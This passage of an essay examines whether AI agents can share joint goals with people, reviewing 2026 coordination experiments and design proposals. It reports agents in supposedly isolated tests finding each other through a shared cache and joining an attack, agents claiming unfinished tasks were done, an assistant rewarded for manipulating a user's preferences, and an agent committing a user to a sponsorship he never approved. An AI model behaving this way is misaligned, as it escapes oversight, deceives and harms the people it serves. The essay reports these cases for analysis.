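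### Puzzles and menus with divided information

In *PARLEY*, Hernandez and Wilson (2026) gave pairs of agents four puzzles that neither agent could solve alone. Every agent was GPT-4o, again an older model, and each puzzle had 100 attempts. The figures for people come from related experiments with different formats, so the comparison is rough.

| Puzzle | How it divides the partners | Agents' success | People in related tasks |
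|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols | One sees a sequence of abstract figures, the other has to reproduce it | 34% | 78–96% |
| Grid | One can place only crosses, the other only noughts | 73% | about 80–90% |
| Scenes | Each sees a picture with different objects missing | 80% | about 70–85% |
| Map | One sees the map, the other moves | 55% | about 87% |

People in such tasks often forget that their partner sees something different. The agents more often went along with whatever their partner said, and when an approach failed, they tended to repeat it, while people would try another. Adding instructions on how to repair these problems raised the average success rate from 60.5% to 70.5%, so the agents could respond to each other better than they did by default.

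People seem to put a lot of effort into repairing mistakes and misunderstandings with a partner. In *Humans' ALMANAC*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) had 25 pairs of people do a version of the map task. The participants labeled each of their 2,987 actions with what they thought about the team's goal, what they thought their partner intended, and why they acted. In an average session, people used about a quarter of their actions to check something with their partner and about an eighth to repair a mistake or misunderstanding. Six language models had only limited success at inferring the labels.

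In *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on menu tasks, with internal reasoning switched off. Two agents each knew part of what was in the kitchen and part of what the guests liked, and had to agree on a menu. The researchers also gave all the information to a single agent. The best possible menu scored 100.

In a menu-planning task, GPT-5.1 scored 96 in pairs and 97 alone when the information came as numbers. When the guests' tastes were described in ordinary language, it scored 56 in pairs and 91 alone. The pairs produced a valid menu only 60% of the time, and invalid menus scored 0, so the valid ones must have averaged about 93. Pairs that produced a valid menu therefore pleased the guests about as well as the single agent did. In a different task, dividing up jobs, groups of GPT-4.1-mini agents scored higher than a single agent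 (50 against 41), perhaps because discussion gave them a chance to correct mistakes.

In both sets of experiments, agents coordinate on a goal that somebody else gave them. It could still be a joint goal, just as two cooks can share the goal of making a soup that a head chef ordered. But these tasks all require a partner's information or actions, so an agent that was only using its partner to get a result would also talk, listen and try again. The follow-up to the interruption test avoided this problem by including games that a child could play alone, but neither set of experiments with language-model agents included tasks that an agent could do alone.

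### Compromise without much give and take

In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) studied how partners adjust to each other over time. Each player chose one of nine places to look for food, and the more rewarding places were more dangerous. Players first played alone, then in pairs. Each pair went to the midpoint of their two choices and shared the result equally. The players were 800 agents, all running Llama-3.3-70B with instructions to be cautious, neutral or bold. The researchers compared them with 764 people who had done the same task.

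Among both people and agents, cautious players became bolder and bold players more cautious, so on average the pairs seemed to compromise in much the same way. But people responded about five times as strongly as agents to their distance from their partner. People also reciprocated a partner's last move towards them, while the researchers couldn't detect this in the agents.

Okada and colleagues also estimated how much each player cared about the partner's outcome, which is similar to the weight w in the kitchen example. The average was 0.34 for people and 0.21 for agents, and the estimate was zero or negative for 42% of the agents. These estimates come from a model fitted to the players' choices, which was the best fit for only 53% of the agents. The instructions to be bold or cautious may also have made the agents stubborn. Even so, two players can end up near each other without either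 adjusting much to what the other just did, so a compromise is weak evidence of a joint goal.

### Coordinating without knowing of a partner

In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave agents instructions that didn't mention a partner. Four agents each received short arithmetic problems and a place to store notes, which was described as part of their own workspace but was actually shared by all four. Two of the agents had halves of one problem. In one run, one of them had to add up the digits of 861298, which makes 34, and multiply the result by a number it didn't have. The other could work out that number, 39, from the digits of 659838. Both needed the product, 1,326.

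In one comparison, two agents each held half of the information needed to solve a problem. With a common store, each agent saved its half under the name used in the problem, checked the store again, found the missing number and submitted the right answer. Both agents succeeded in 49 of 50 runs with the common store, and in 47 of 50 when a second researcher rebuilt the experiment independently. They never succeeded with private stores.

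The coordination depended on an ordinary instruction, "check your workspace again before submitting". In all 50 runs with this instruction, at least one agent running GPT-6 Astra, a current frontier model, read another agent's note, compared with 1 of 50 runs without it. The nine models in the main study also differed in how often they saved a partial result, with some always doing so and others never.

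This is the clearest case of a coordinated outcome without a joint goal. The notes had no names on them, so an agent could easily have mistaken its partner's number for one it had saved itself. Nobody had told the agent that it had a partner, so it couldn't have wanted the two of them to solve the problem together. Even Butterfill's undemanding notion of a shared goal requires each partner to expect the result to come from their common efforts.

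Agents that do find out about each other may behave differently. Abrahamsson and colleagues mention an incident in July 2026, when agents in supposedly isolated tests at OpenAI noticed one another through a shared software cache and turned it into a message board. Investigators counted about 1,200 agents on the board, and about 700 joined an attack on the company Hugging Face. Agents that organise through messages come much closer to having a shared plan than agents that merely find a useful number. But these counts don't show whether any of the agents cared about acting together or whether each was just using the others' findings.

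### What people like in a machine teammate

In a study by Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, people played a game with simple rule-based programs, not language models. A person and a program tried to catch as many moving targets as possible for a team score. One of the five programs ignored the person. The other four planned in much the same way but adjusted for the person, for instance by keeping their distance, avoiding a target the person was already chasing, or going for targets the person probably wouldn't want.

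Each participant tried two programs and picked a favourite, once with few targets on the screen and once with many. When targets were scarce, the program that ignored people produced the best team score, but people chose it only 20% of the time, compared with 23% when targets were plentiful. People chose a program called Omit 65% of the time, and it came a close second on team score when targets were scarce, so its considerate behaviour lowered the score very little.

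People preferred programs whose scores were close to their own, but neither score alone predicted their choice well. When targets were scarce, people disliked programs that took targets they were chasing. They seem to have wanted to make a real contribution. Many explained their choice by saying a program was or wasn't a good teammate.

None of these programs had a joint goal with a person. A few rules about keeping out of the way were enough to make people feel they were on a team, so that feeling is poor evidence that a machine shares a goal. The result also suggests that a fetcher who left Ana enough of the cooking could give her much of what people want from a teammate.

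### Bratman's conditions and present agents

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, uses Bratman's account of shared cooperative activity to consider who should pay when an AI agent causes harm. In one case, taken from a newspaper report, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. The man and the agent both had plans for getting him to Davos, but the plans didn't mesh because he had never agreed to pay for a sponsorship.

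Yao lists five conditions and concludes that current agents create a "functional illusion" of meeting them. The agents adjust to feedback, break a user's goal into steps and keep track of a long conversation, so people trust them as they would trust a partner. We can check each condition separately using the experiments described above.

| Condition | Signs that agents meet it | Reasons for doubt |
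|---|---|---|
| Each intends that they act together | They work towards a goal that somebody has given to both | They may only be using each other to reach it |
| Their plans fit together | Pairs solve puzzles and agree on menus | Some ask a partner to act in a room it can't enter |
| Each responds to the other | They move towards a partner's choices | They repeat failed approaches and hardly react to a partner's last move |
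| Each persists while the other does | They carry on through long tasks | Some report a task as finished when it isn't |
| All this is common knowledge | They send each other messages about the task | They often fail to make sure that a partner knows what they have done |

Language-model agents may not persist with a goal on their own. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 their own email accounts and computers for two weeks. The agents could have set themselves reminders and pursued a goal over several days, but they rarely did. They mostly waited for detailed instructions, even when an owner had told them to act on their own. Faulty scheduling software may partly explain this, but the agents' behavior didn't change after the researchers upgraded it.

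Most of the doubts in the table are about how well agents cooperate, but people who cooperate badly can still share a goal, as when two forgetful cooks misunderstand each other while making soup together. Yao's own reason for doubt is more fundamental. He says that current systems don't form "we-intentions", have no normative commitments and can't take part in genuine common knowledge. He doesn't test this claim, and the article he cites for it is from 2004, long before language-model agents existed.

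Two of these requirements, special "we-intentions" and commitments, also go beyond Bratman's account of acting together, though Gilbert's does require commitments. An agent could lack both and still meet Bratman's conditions. It is harder to tell whether an agent has ordinary intentions at all. If it does, it isn't obvious why it couldn't have one about what it and Ana do together.

### Whether behaviour can settle the matter

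Psychologists credited toddlers with joint goals on the basis of behaviour. An 18-month-old who pushes a handle towards an adult can't explain what she intends. Someone might object that no behaviour could show that a language-model agent has a joint goal, because language models learn from an enormous amount of writing by and about people who cooperate and could produce the right words and actions without having the goal. But if behaviour can never be enough, the experiments with children and apes can't show joint goals either.

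I think this reply defeats the general objection, but a toddler's behavior is still better evidence of joint goals than an agent's. When a language model writes "let's work through this together", it could easily be imitating the thousands of descriptions of good teammates in its training data. A toddler who calls a partner back can't be imitating such descriptions, because she hasn't read them. Toddlers also grow into people who can tell us about their joint goals, and we have no similar reason to give agents the benefit of the doubt.

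Asking the agents about their goals won't help much. Chen and colleagues could ask people what they had been thinking, and people's answers are at least some evidence. Okada's agents judged who was responsible for a result, but these judgments had little to do with how far they had compromised. Riemer's models made predictions and then ignored them. An agent's statement that it shares Ana's goal may have just as little to do with how it acts.

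The experiments with toddlers were convincing because of their controls. Most experiments with agents measure only how often a pair succeeds, and almost any motive could produce a high success rate.

In principle, agents are easier to test than children, because a researcher can run the same agent 50 times and change one sentence. Suppose two agents are writing a report that either could finish alone, and one stops responding halfway through. If the other agent's only goal is the report, it should finish the work alone. If it has a joint goal, it should first try to bring its partner back, and it should be less satisfied if somebody else supplies a finished report.

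Researchers would then need to vary the instructions. If agents tried to bring a partner back only when told to, the instruction would explain their behaviour. It would be more impressive if they did so after being told only to "write this together". People, too, often begin sharing a goal because of a few words, such as "want to take a walk?", and then respond sensibly to interruptions those words didn't cover.

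## Whether AI systems should share goals with people

If an agent tried to bring Ana back to the stove when she stopped cooking, and objected when the neighbour supplied the soup, it would pass the kind of test psychologists give toddlers. But Ana might not want such a helper. Engineers have to decide what kind of helper to build, and researchers have proposed several answers.

Russell's answer is to infer and serve. His machine is the fetcher, made as well informed and willing as possible.

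Emmett Shear, who founded the streaming site Twitch and was briefly interim chief executive of OpenAI, wants machines to be partners. He later founded Softmax, which works on what he calls "organic alignment". Softmax's *Train, eval, test, repeat* defines this as the process by which individuals learn to form flourishing wholes, as cells form organisms and people form societies. The company studies how agents learn "when and how to share goals". According to Core Memory, which interviewed the founders when Softmax launched, the company wants to fuse the goals of humans and AIs.

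In The Cognitive Revolution's *Controlling Tools or Aligning Creatures?*, a podcast conversation with Séb Krier of Google DeepMind, Shear compares alignment to what keeps a family together. Family members have to keep adjusting to each other rather than agree once, and if they stop, the family falls apart. He wants AI systems to take part in this process as good teammates and to be able to learn that they were wrong.

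Tomasello (2025) suggests that AI research learn from evolution, which gave humans shared agency, and this lends some support to the same conclusion. He also credits joint and collective agencies with making human culture possible. But his proposal is about making AI models more like people, so it is more relevant to how to build a partner than to whether Ana needs one.

*Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration* (Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) proposes a lasting record of a worker's goals that both people and AI systems can consult. For each goal, the record contains answers to seven questions: what, who, who else, when, where, why and how. "Why" links a goal to the larger goals it serves, and "how" links it to the steps towards it. People state some of the goals, and the system proposes others that it infers from their documents, meetings and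 messages. The record distinguishes goals that a person has endorsed from the system's guesses.

In Ana's kitchen, the record would link the soup to the dinner she promised her sister. An assistant that found the leeks rotten could then suggest another dish her sister likes. Ana and the assistant could both see the goal, which gives them some of the common ground a joint goal needs. But the goal would still be Ana's, and the assistant might not share it. Molinaro and colleagues accept that a system can represent a goal without acting on it, and call their proposal "infrastructure for alignment rather than a solution to alignment itself".

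### Preferences that form during the work

One argument for building partners starts from how people come to want things:

1. People form some of their preferences while they work.
2. An assistant that treats those preferences as fixed will miss or distort them.
3. Partners who deliberate together can revise their goal openly.
4. So, at least when the goal isn't settled yet, an AI system should share it with the person.

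Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) defend something close to the first premise in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, arguing that people construct preferences out of reasons and values. When Ana chooses a dinner, she considers that soup is cheap, that her sister is coming and that cream is unhealthy, and she forms a preference for soup. She doesn't start with a ranking of every possible dinner, and sometimes she can't form one because she can't put her values on one scale.

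As Molinaro and colleagues report, Bond, Carlson and Keeney found experimentally in 2008 that people often left out objectives that they later recognised as important. But people who recognise an objective when they see it may have had it all along and failed to mention it, so the finding is better evidence that people's first statements are incomplete than that their preferences form later.

The difference matters for design. If Ana already prefers risotto and has only forgotten to say so, there is a right answer for the assistant to find, and good questions may be enough. If she forms a preference only while talking with the assistant, the conversation helps create it, and a different conversation might have led to another preference.

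### An assistant that changes what it measures

An assistant that treats preferences as fixed may keep making the soup Ana wanted an hour ago even if she no longer wants it. Engineers can fix this by letting the unknown preference in an assistance game vary over time, which doesn't require making the assistant a partner. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that defenders of the preference-based approach, including Russell, already list changing preferences among its difficulties.

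Distortion is harder to fix. Suppose Ana is undecided but would choose risotto if the assistant left her to think. The assistant succeeds with soup 95% of the time and with risotto 60% of the time. A successful dinner of the kind she wants scores 10, and a failed one scores 0. If the assistant waits, its expected score is 6. If it first talks her into wanting soup, its expected score is 9.5. Scoring the assistant on how well dinner matches what Ana wants when it is served therefore rewards it for talking her into soup.

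The assistant can do this even if it predicts Ana perfectly. The designer can't easily fix the problem by scoring dinner against what she wanted at the start, because she was undecided then. Existing systems have some influence of this kind. Molinaro and colleagues cite 2026 work by Kim, Mindel and others in which AI systems shaped a task's requirements in ways users didn't always recognise.

A partner wouldn't necessarily be any better. If it prefers soup, it has its own reason to talk Ana into soup, besides any reason its training gave it. Knowing that the assistant is trying to influence her, and why, would protect her. The argument for sharing therefore depends heavily on the word "openly" in its third premise.

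### Revising a goal in the open

People often deliberate about a goal with somebody who doesn't share it. An architect, for example, may ask a couple about their habits, draw alternative plans, give her opinion of each, and persuade them that they want a bigger kitchen and a smaller hall. The couple's goal has changed, but it is still theirs, and the architect doesn't want the house for herself. An assistant could help Ana choose a dinner in the same way.

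The premises therefore support building machines that deliberate with people, but they don't show that the machines must share people's goals. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject preferences as the target of alignment, and they don't recommend partnership in their place. They criticise four ideas that they call "preferentist":

- people act roughly as if they were maximising a utility function;
- rational agents, including AI systems, should maximise expected utility;
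- a system is aligned with one person if it satisfies her preferences;
- a system is aligned with many people if it satisfies their combined preferences.

They propose that AI systems follow norms suited to their social roles, and that everyone with a relevant stake should negotiate and agree on those norms. A system with a narrow task would follow the norms of that task, and a general assistant would try to live up to the ideal of a good assistant. A good assistant might remind Ana about her blood pressure, wait while she thinks, and tell her when it has a reason to favour soup, and it could still be a fetcher while doing all this.

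This is a proposal rather than a finding. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe their paper as a broad critical review with a research agenda, and say they don't aim to settle any single thesis. The proposal also replaces one difficulty with another, because people will disagree about what a good assistant does. But many people could at least discuss that role, and the assistant wouldn't have to infer the answer from Ana's hesitations.

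An experiment that Molinaro and colleagues cite gives a reason to limit how much the machine contributes. Chi, Rietsche and others found in 2026 that people were more likely to act on goals they had set themselves than on goals an AI had written, even when the AI's goals were equally relevant and better formulated. People seem to have felt ownership of the goals they set themselves. A goal that Ana and the assistant worked out together would fall between the two, so we can't infer from this result how committed she would be to it.

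### A partner that can refuse

A fellow cook has a say in what she and Ana make. If a machine has a say too, it can steer Ana or refuse to go along with her, which Shear sees as an advantage. He thinks a very powerful tool that does whatever people tell it would be almost as dangerous as one nobody controls, because people's wishes aren't wise enough for that much power. A mad king depends on others to carry out his orders, and eventually they stop listening. A machine that cares about people would likewise refuse a really bad request.

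A machine can refuse a request without sharing a goal with the person who makes it. A pharmacist turns away a forged prescription because of the norms of her job, whatever she thinks of the customer's plans. A partner can also refuse harmless requests, such as declining to make salad because it would rather have soup. That is fair between two cooks, since both have to eat the result. But the same AI system might work in a million kitchens, and its preference for soup would then influence what is cooked in all of them.

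Shear's plan also relies on the machine caring about the right people. He describes care as a weighting over states of the world, based on how much each state matters to an agent. This is close to the weight w in the kitchen example, and he adds that people can care about their enemies and wish them harm. He explains that Softmax trains agents on as many social situations as possible, including competing, forming and breaking teams, and changing the rules, and then adapts them to the situation it wants. This resembles how developers train language models on text of every kind before adapting them to one task.

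Such training could well make agents better at working out what others want. Softmax now runs leagues of multiplayer games in which people's coding agents compete and cooperate for rank. But an agent that learns about others in order to raise its rank may come to care about its rank. Something other than this training has to make the agent put a positive weight on people. Shear concedes that nobody knows how to build a machine that learns morality as people do, and he sees this as a reason to work on it.

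### Who chose the machine's ends

In *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?*, Evans, Robbins and Bryson (2023) object to the word "collaboration", arguing that it implies partners of similar status, with comparable abilities to act intentionally or bear moral responsibility. A machine may choose its means quite freely, but a person always chooses its ends, and that person's interests may differ from those of whoever works with the machine. For example, most people's AI "co-workers" will probably belong to their employers.

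Suppose a supermarket provides Ana's assistant and has too many leeks in stock. The assistant says that it would love to make leek soup tonight. Ana is negotiating with the supermarket, though she thinks she is deliberating with a fellow cook. If the assistant then holds her to their agreement, it is hard to see why she would owe it anything. Evans and colleagues don't make this argument about obligation, but it follows naturally from what they say about ends. On Gilbert's account, partners can make demands of each other because they made a commitment together, but here the supermarket decided what Ana's partner would say.

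One could reply that parents, schools and employers also shape people's goals, and we still cooperate with those people. A shop assistant who recommends leeks on her manager's orders can still be a pleasant partner in planning a dinner. *Instrumental Robots* reports a related view held by the philosopher Sven Nyholm. He thinks a machine acting under human supervision is acting together with people, so questions about responsibility should draw on theories of collaboration.

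The reply shows that differences in status don't rule out acting together, but it is less convincing about obligations. Ana should treat the shop assistant as a party to an agreement partly because the assistant can refuse an order she finds dishonest, resign or complain about her pay. *The Potential and Limitations of Artificial Colleagues* (Bieber and Unruh, 2025) rejects Nyholm and Smids's claim that robots can be good colleagues, and proposes giving strict priority to relationships between human colleagues.

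Shear would agree that the relationship is lopsided, but he draws a different conclusion. He says that if a machine is a being, steering it without letting it steer back is slavery. Krier answers that even a very general AI could remain a tool that extends what people can do, and that being wrong in either direction would do harm. They don't resolve this, but the case for partnership doesn't depend on an answer. Shear thinks that today's chatbots have no coherent self or desires and mostly reflect the person talking to them. He supports steering systems that are more like tools, so his proposal to give machines an equal say applies to later systems.

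### Bad goals and machine teams

People can share a bad goal, as the bank robbers in the discussion of Gilbert did, and sharing it doesn't make it better. Sharing may even make things worse, because a committed partner urges the one having second thoughts to continue. If Ana stops halfway through writing a dishonest insurance claim with an assistant, she needs the assistant to let her.

Two partners can fully agree on a goal that harms a third person, and nothing in the idea of a joint goal prevents this. Protection has to come from outside the pair, possibly from role norms like those Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose, because people who will never use the assistant also have a say in them.

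Decent goals don't guarantee a good result either. *AI and Ethics When Human Beings Collaborate With AI Agents* argues that actions that are each correct can add up to something wrong, and recommends that each party monitor what the other does. If Ana and the assistant both salt the soup, each may have added the right amount, but the soup will be too salty. This favours partnership, or at least the habits that go with it, because partners keep track of what each other is doing.

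AI systems might also learn to share goals with each other and leave people out. The agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 had found each other even though they were supposed to be isolated. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of models with single models on 12 tasks set in a consultancy and a software team. The teams found more useful solutions than the single models but were less aligned, even though each model counted as aligned by itself.

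This result could have occurred without joint goals, because a team can also go wrong when each member leaves the checking to the others. But it gives reason to doubt that agents that cooperate well with each other will also be good partners for people. Shear suggests putting AI systems in group chats with several people, where they would get practice with humans and couldn't just mirror one user. He admits that current language models are bad at judging when to join in.

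### Five tests

The designs differ most when something goes wrong between Ana and her helper.

| Situation | Infer and serve | Share goals as a partner | Record stated and inferred goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana says only "start dinner" | Infers what she means, or asks | Infers, asks, or suggests what it would like | Looks up what the dinner is for, and asks if still unsure |
| She changes her mind | Follows her once it notices | Expects to discuss it first | Follows her once somebody updates the record |
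| She asks for something harmful | Helps, unless other people's preferences count too | Refuses if it cares about the victim | Needs a separate rule for refusing |
| She quits | Stops, unless she would welcome a reminder | Tries to bring her back | Marks the goal as abandoned |
| She and her sister disagree | Weighs up their preferences | Has a preference of its own to add | Makes the disagreement visible |

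These entries are predictions based on how each design works, and experiments support only a few of them. The evidence is strongest for inferring what unclear instructions mean and asking about them. In the simulated kitchens described earlier, asking questions helped a robot identify the dish more than anything else did. Shear's machine would need the same skill because, as he points out, an instruction only describes a goal, and the machine has to work out the goal from that description.

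It is uncertain whether a written record would help further. Molinaro and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a summary of a report. The right summary depends on whether that person is preparing for a meeting, drafting a proposal or joining a new project, and the record could supply that reason. Molinaro and colleagues haven't tested the full record, however. Lindley and colleagues, who also work at Microsoft, cite a finding by Gloaguen and others that files giving agents background on their work made them more expensive to run and didn't generally improve their success.

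Keeping the record accurate is especially hard when people change their minds. Lindley and colleagues describe a cycle in which collaborators build an understanding, act on it, drift apart and have to rebuild it. They based this on two studies of teams and their own work with agents, and haven't yet tested it prospectively. A record that still lists soup after Ana has moved on to salad could mislead the assistant more than an empty one. Yet if the assistant asked her to approve every small change, she would soon stop reading the questions. A partner would be less likely to miss the change because it is meant to have a say in the decision, but Ana might not want to justify such a small choice.

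Whether an assistant refuses a harmful request depends largely on whose interests count. Suppose Ana asks the assistant to put peanuts in the soup, knowing that her sister is allergic to them. If the assistant's reward depends only on Ana's preferences, it has no reason to refuse. Russell's principles are about human preferences in general, so in a fuller version the sister's preferences would count too, and they should easily outweigh Ana's. Shear's partner would refuse if it cared about the sister as well as Ana, but he qualifies this with "at least in theory". A record linking the peanuts to their purpose might expose the plan, but Ana could write down a false reason.

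When Ana quits, the right response depends on her relationship with the helper. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* that norms of cooperation vary with the relationship, so a boss may give orders to an employee but not the other way round. They imagine a chatbot that changes the subject when a lonely user says he has nobody to talk to. That would be a serious failure in a wellness app, but it might be reasonable in a maths tutor.

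By the same reasoning, an AI running coach could fairly call Ana when she skips a morning run, if she had asked it to, while a kitchen assistant should let her go to bed. The coach needn't share her goal to do this, but it must choose between the commitment she made in January and her wish to stay in bed now. Because her preferences conflict, it can use the norms of coaching to decide. Earp and colleagues also stress that a third party, the company providing the AI, shapes the relationship, and they warn of unhealthy dependence. A company that earns more the longer people use its AI has an incentive to build one that discourages them from leaving.

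An assistant of any design has difficulty serving several people who disagree. Suppose soup is worth 10 to Ana and 0 to her sister, while salad is worth 4 to Ana and 7 to her sister. Salad has the higher total, 11 to 10. Doubling all of Ana's numbers wouldn't change her own ranking, but soup would then win by 20 to 15. The result depends on how the assistant compares one sister's numbers with the other's, and it can't learn that by watching them cook separately. If it asks how much each of them cares, both have a reason to exaggerate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues include this incentive problem among their objections to adding up preferences, and they prefer methods based on agreement. For example, the sisters could agree to take turns choosing.

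A partner with its own preference could make matters worse. If the household voted, the machine would decide every dinner the sisters disagreed about. If it always preferred soup, the sister who likes salad would never win such a vote. Its designers could take away its vote, but then it would have less say than a fellow cook.

The record could show the sisters where their goals overlap and conflict, without having a vote itself. At work, however, the same kind of record might show a manager what each employee hopes to achieve, including goals the system has only guessed. Molinaro and colleagues therefore want to limit who can see which goals, and don't want a guess to count as something the person has endorsed. An assistant that has noticed Ana reading about restaurant jobs shouldn't record "leave the company" as her goal where her employer can find it.
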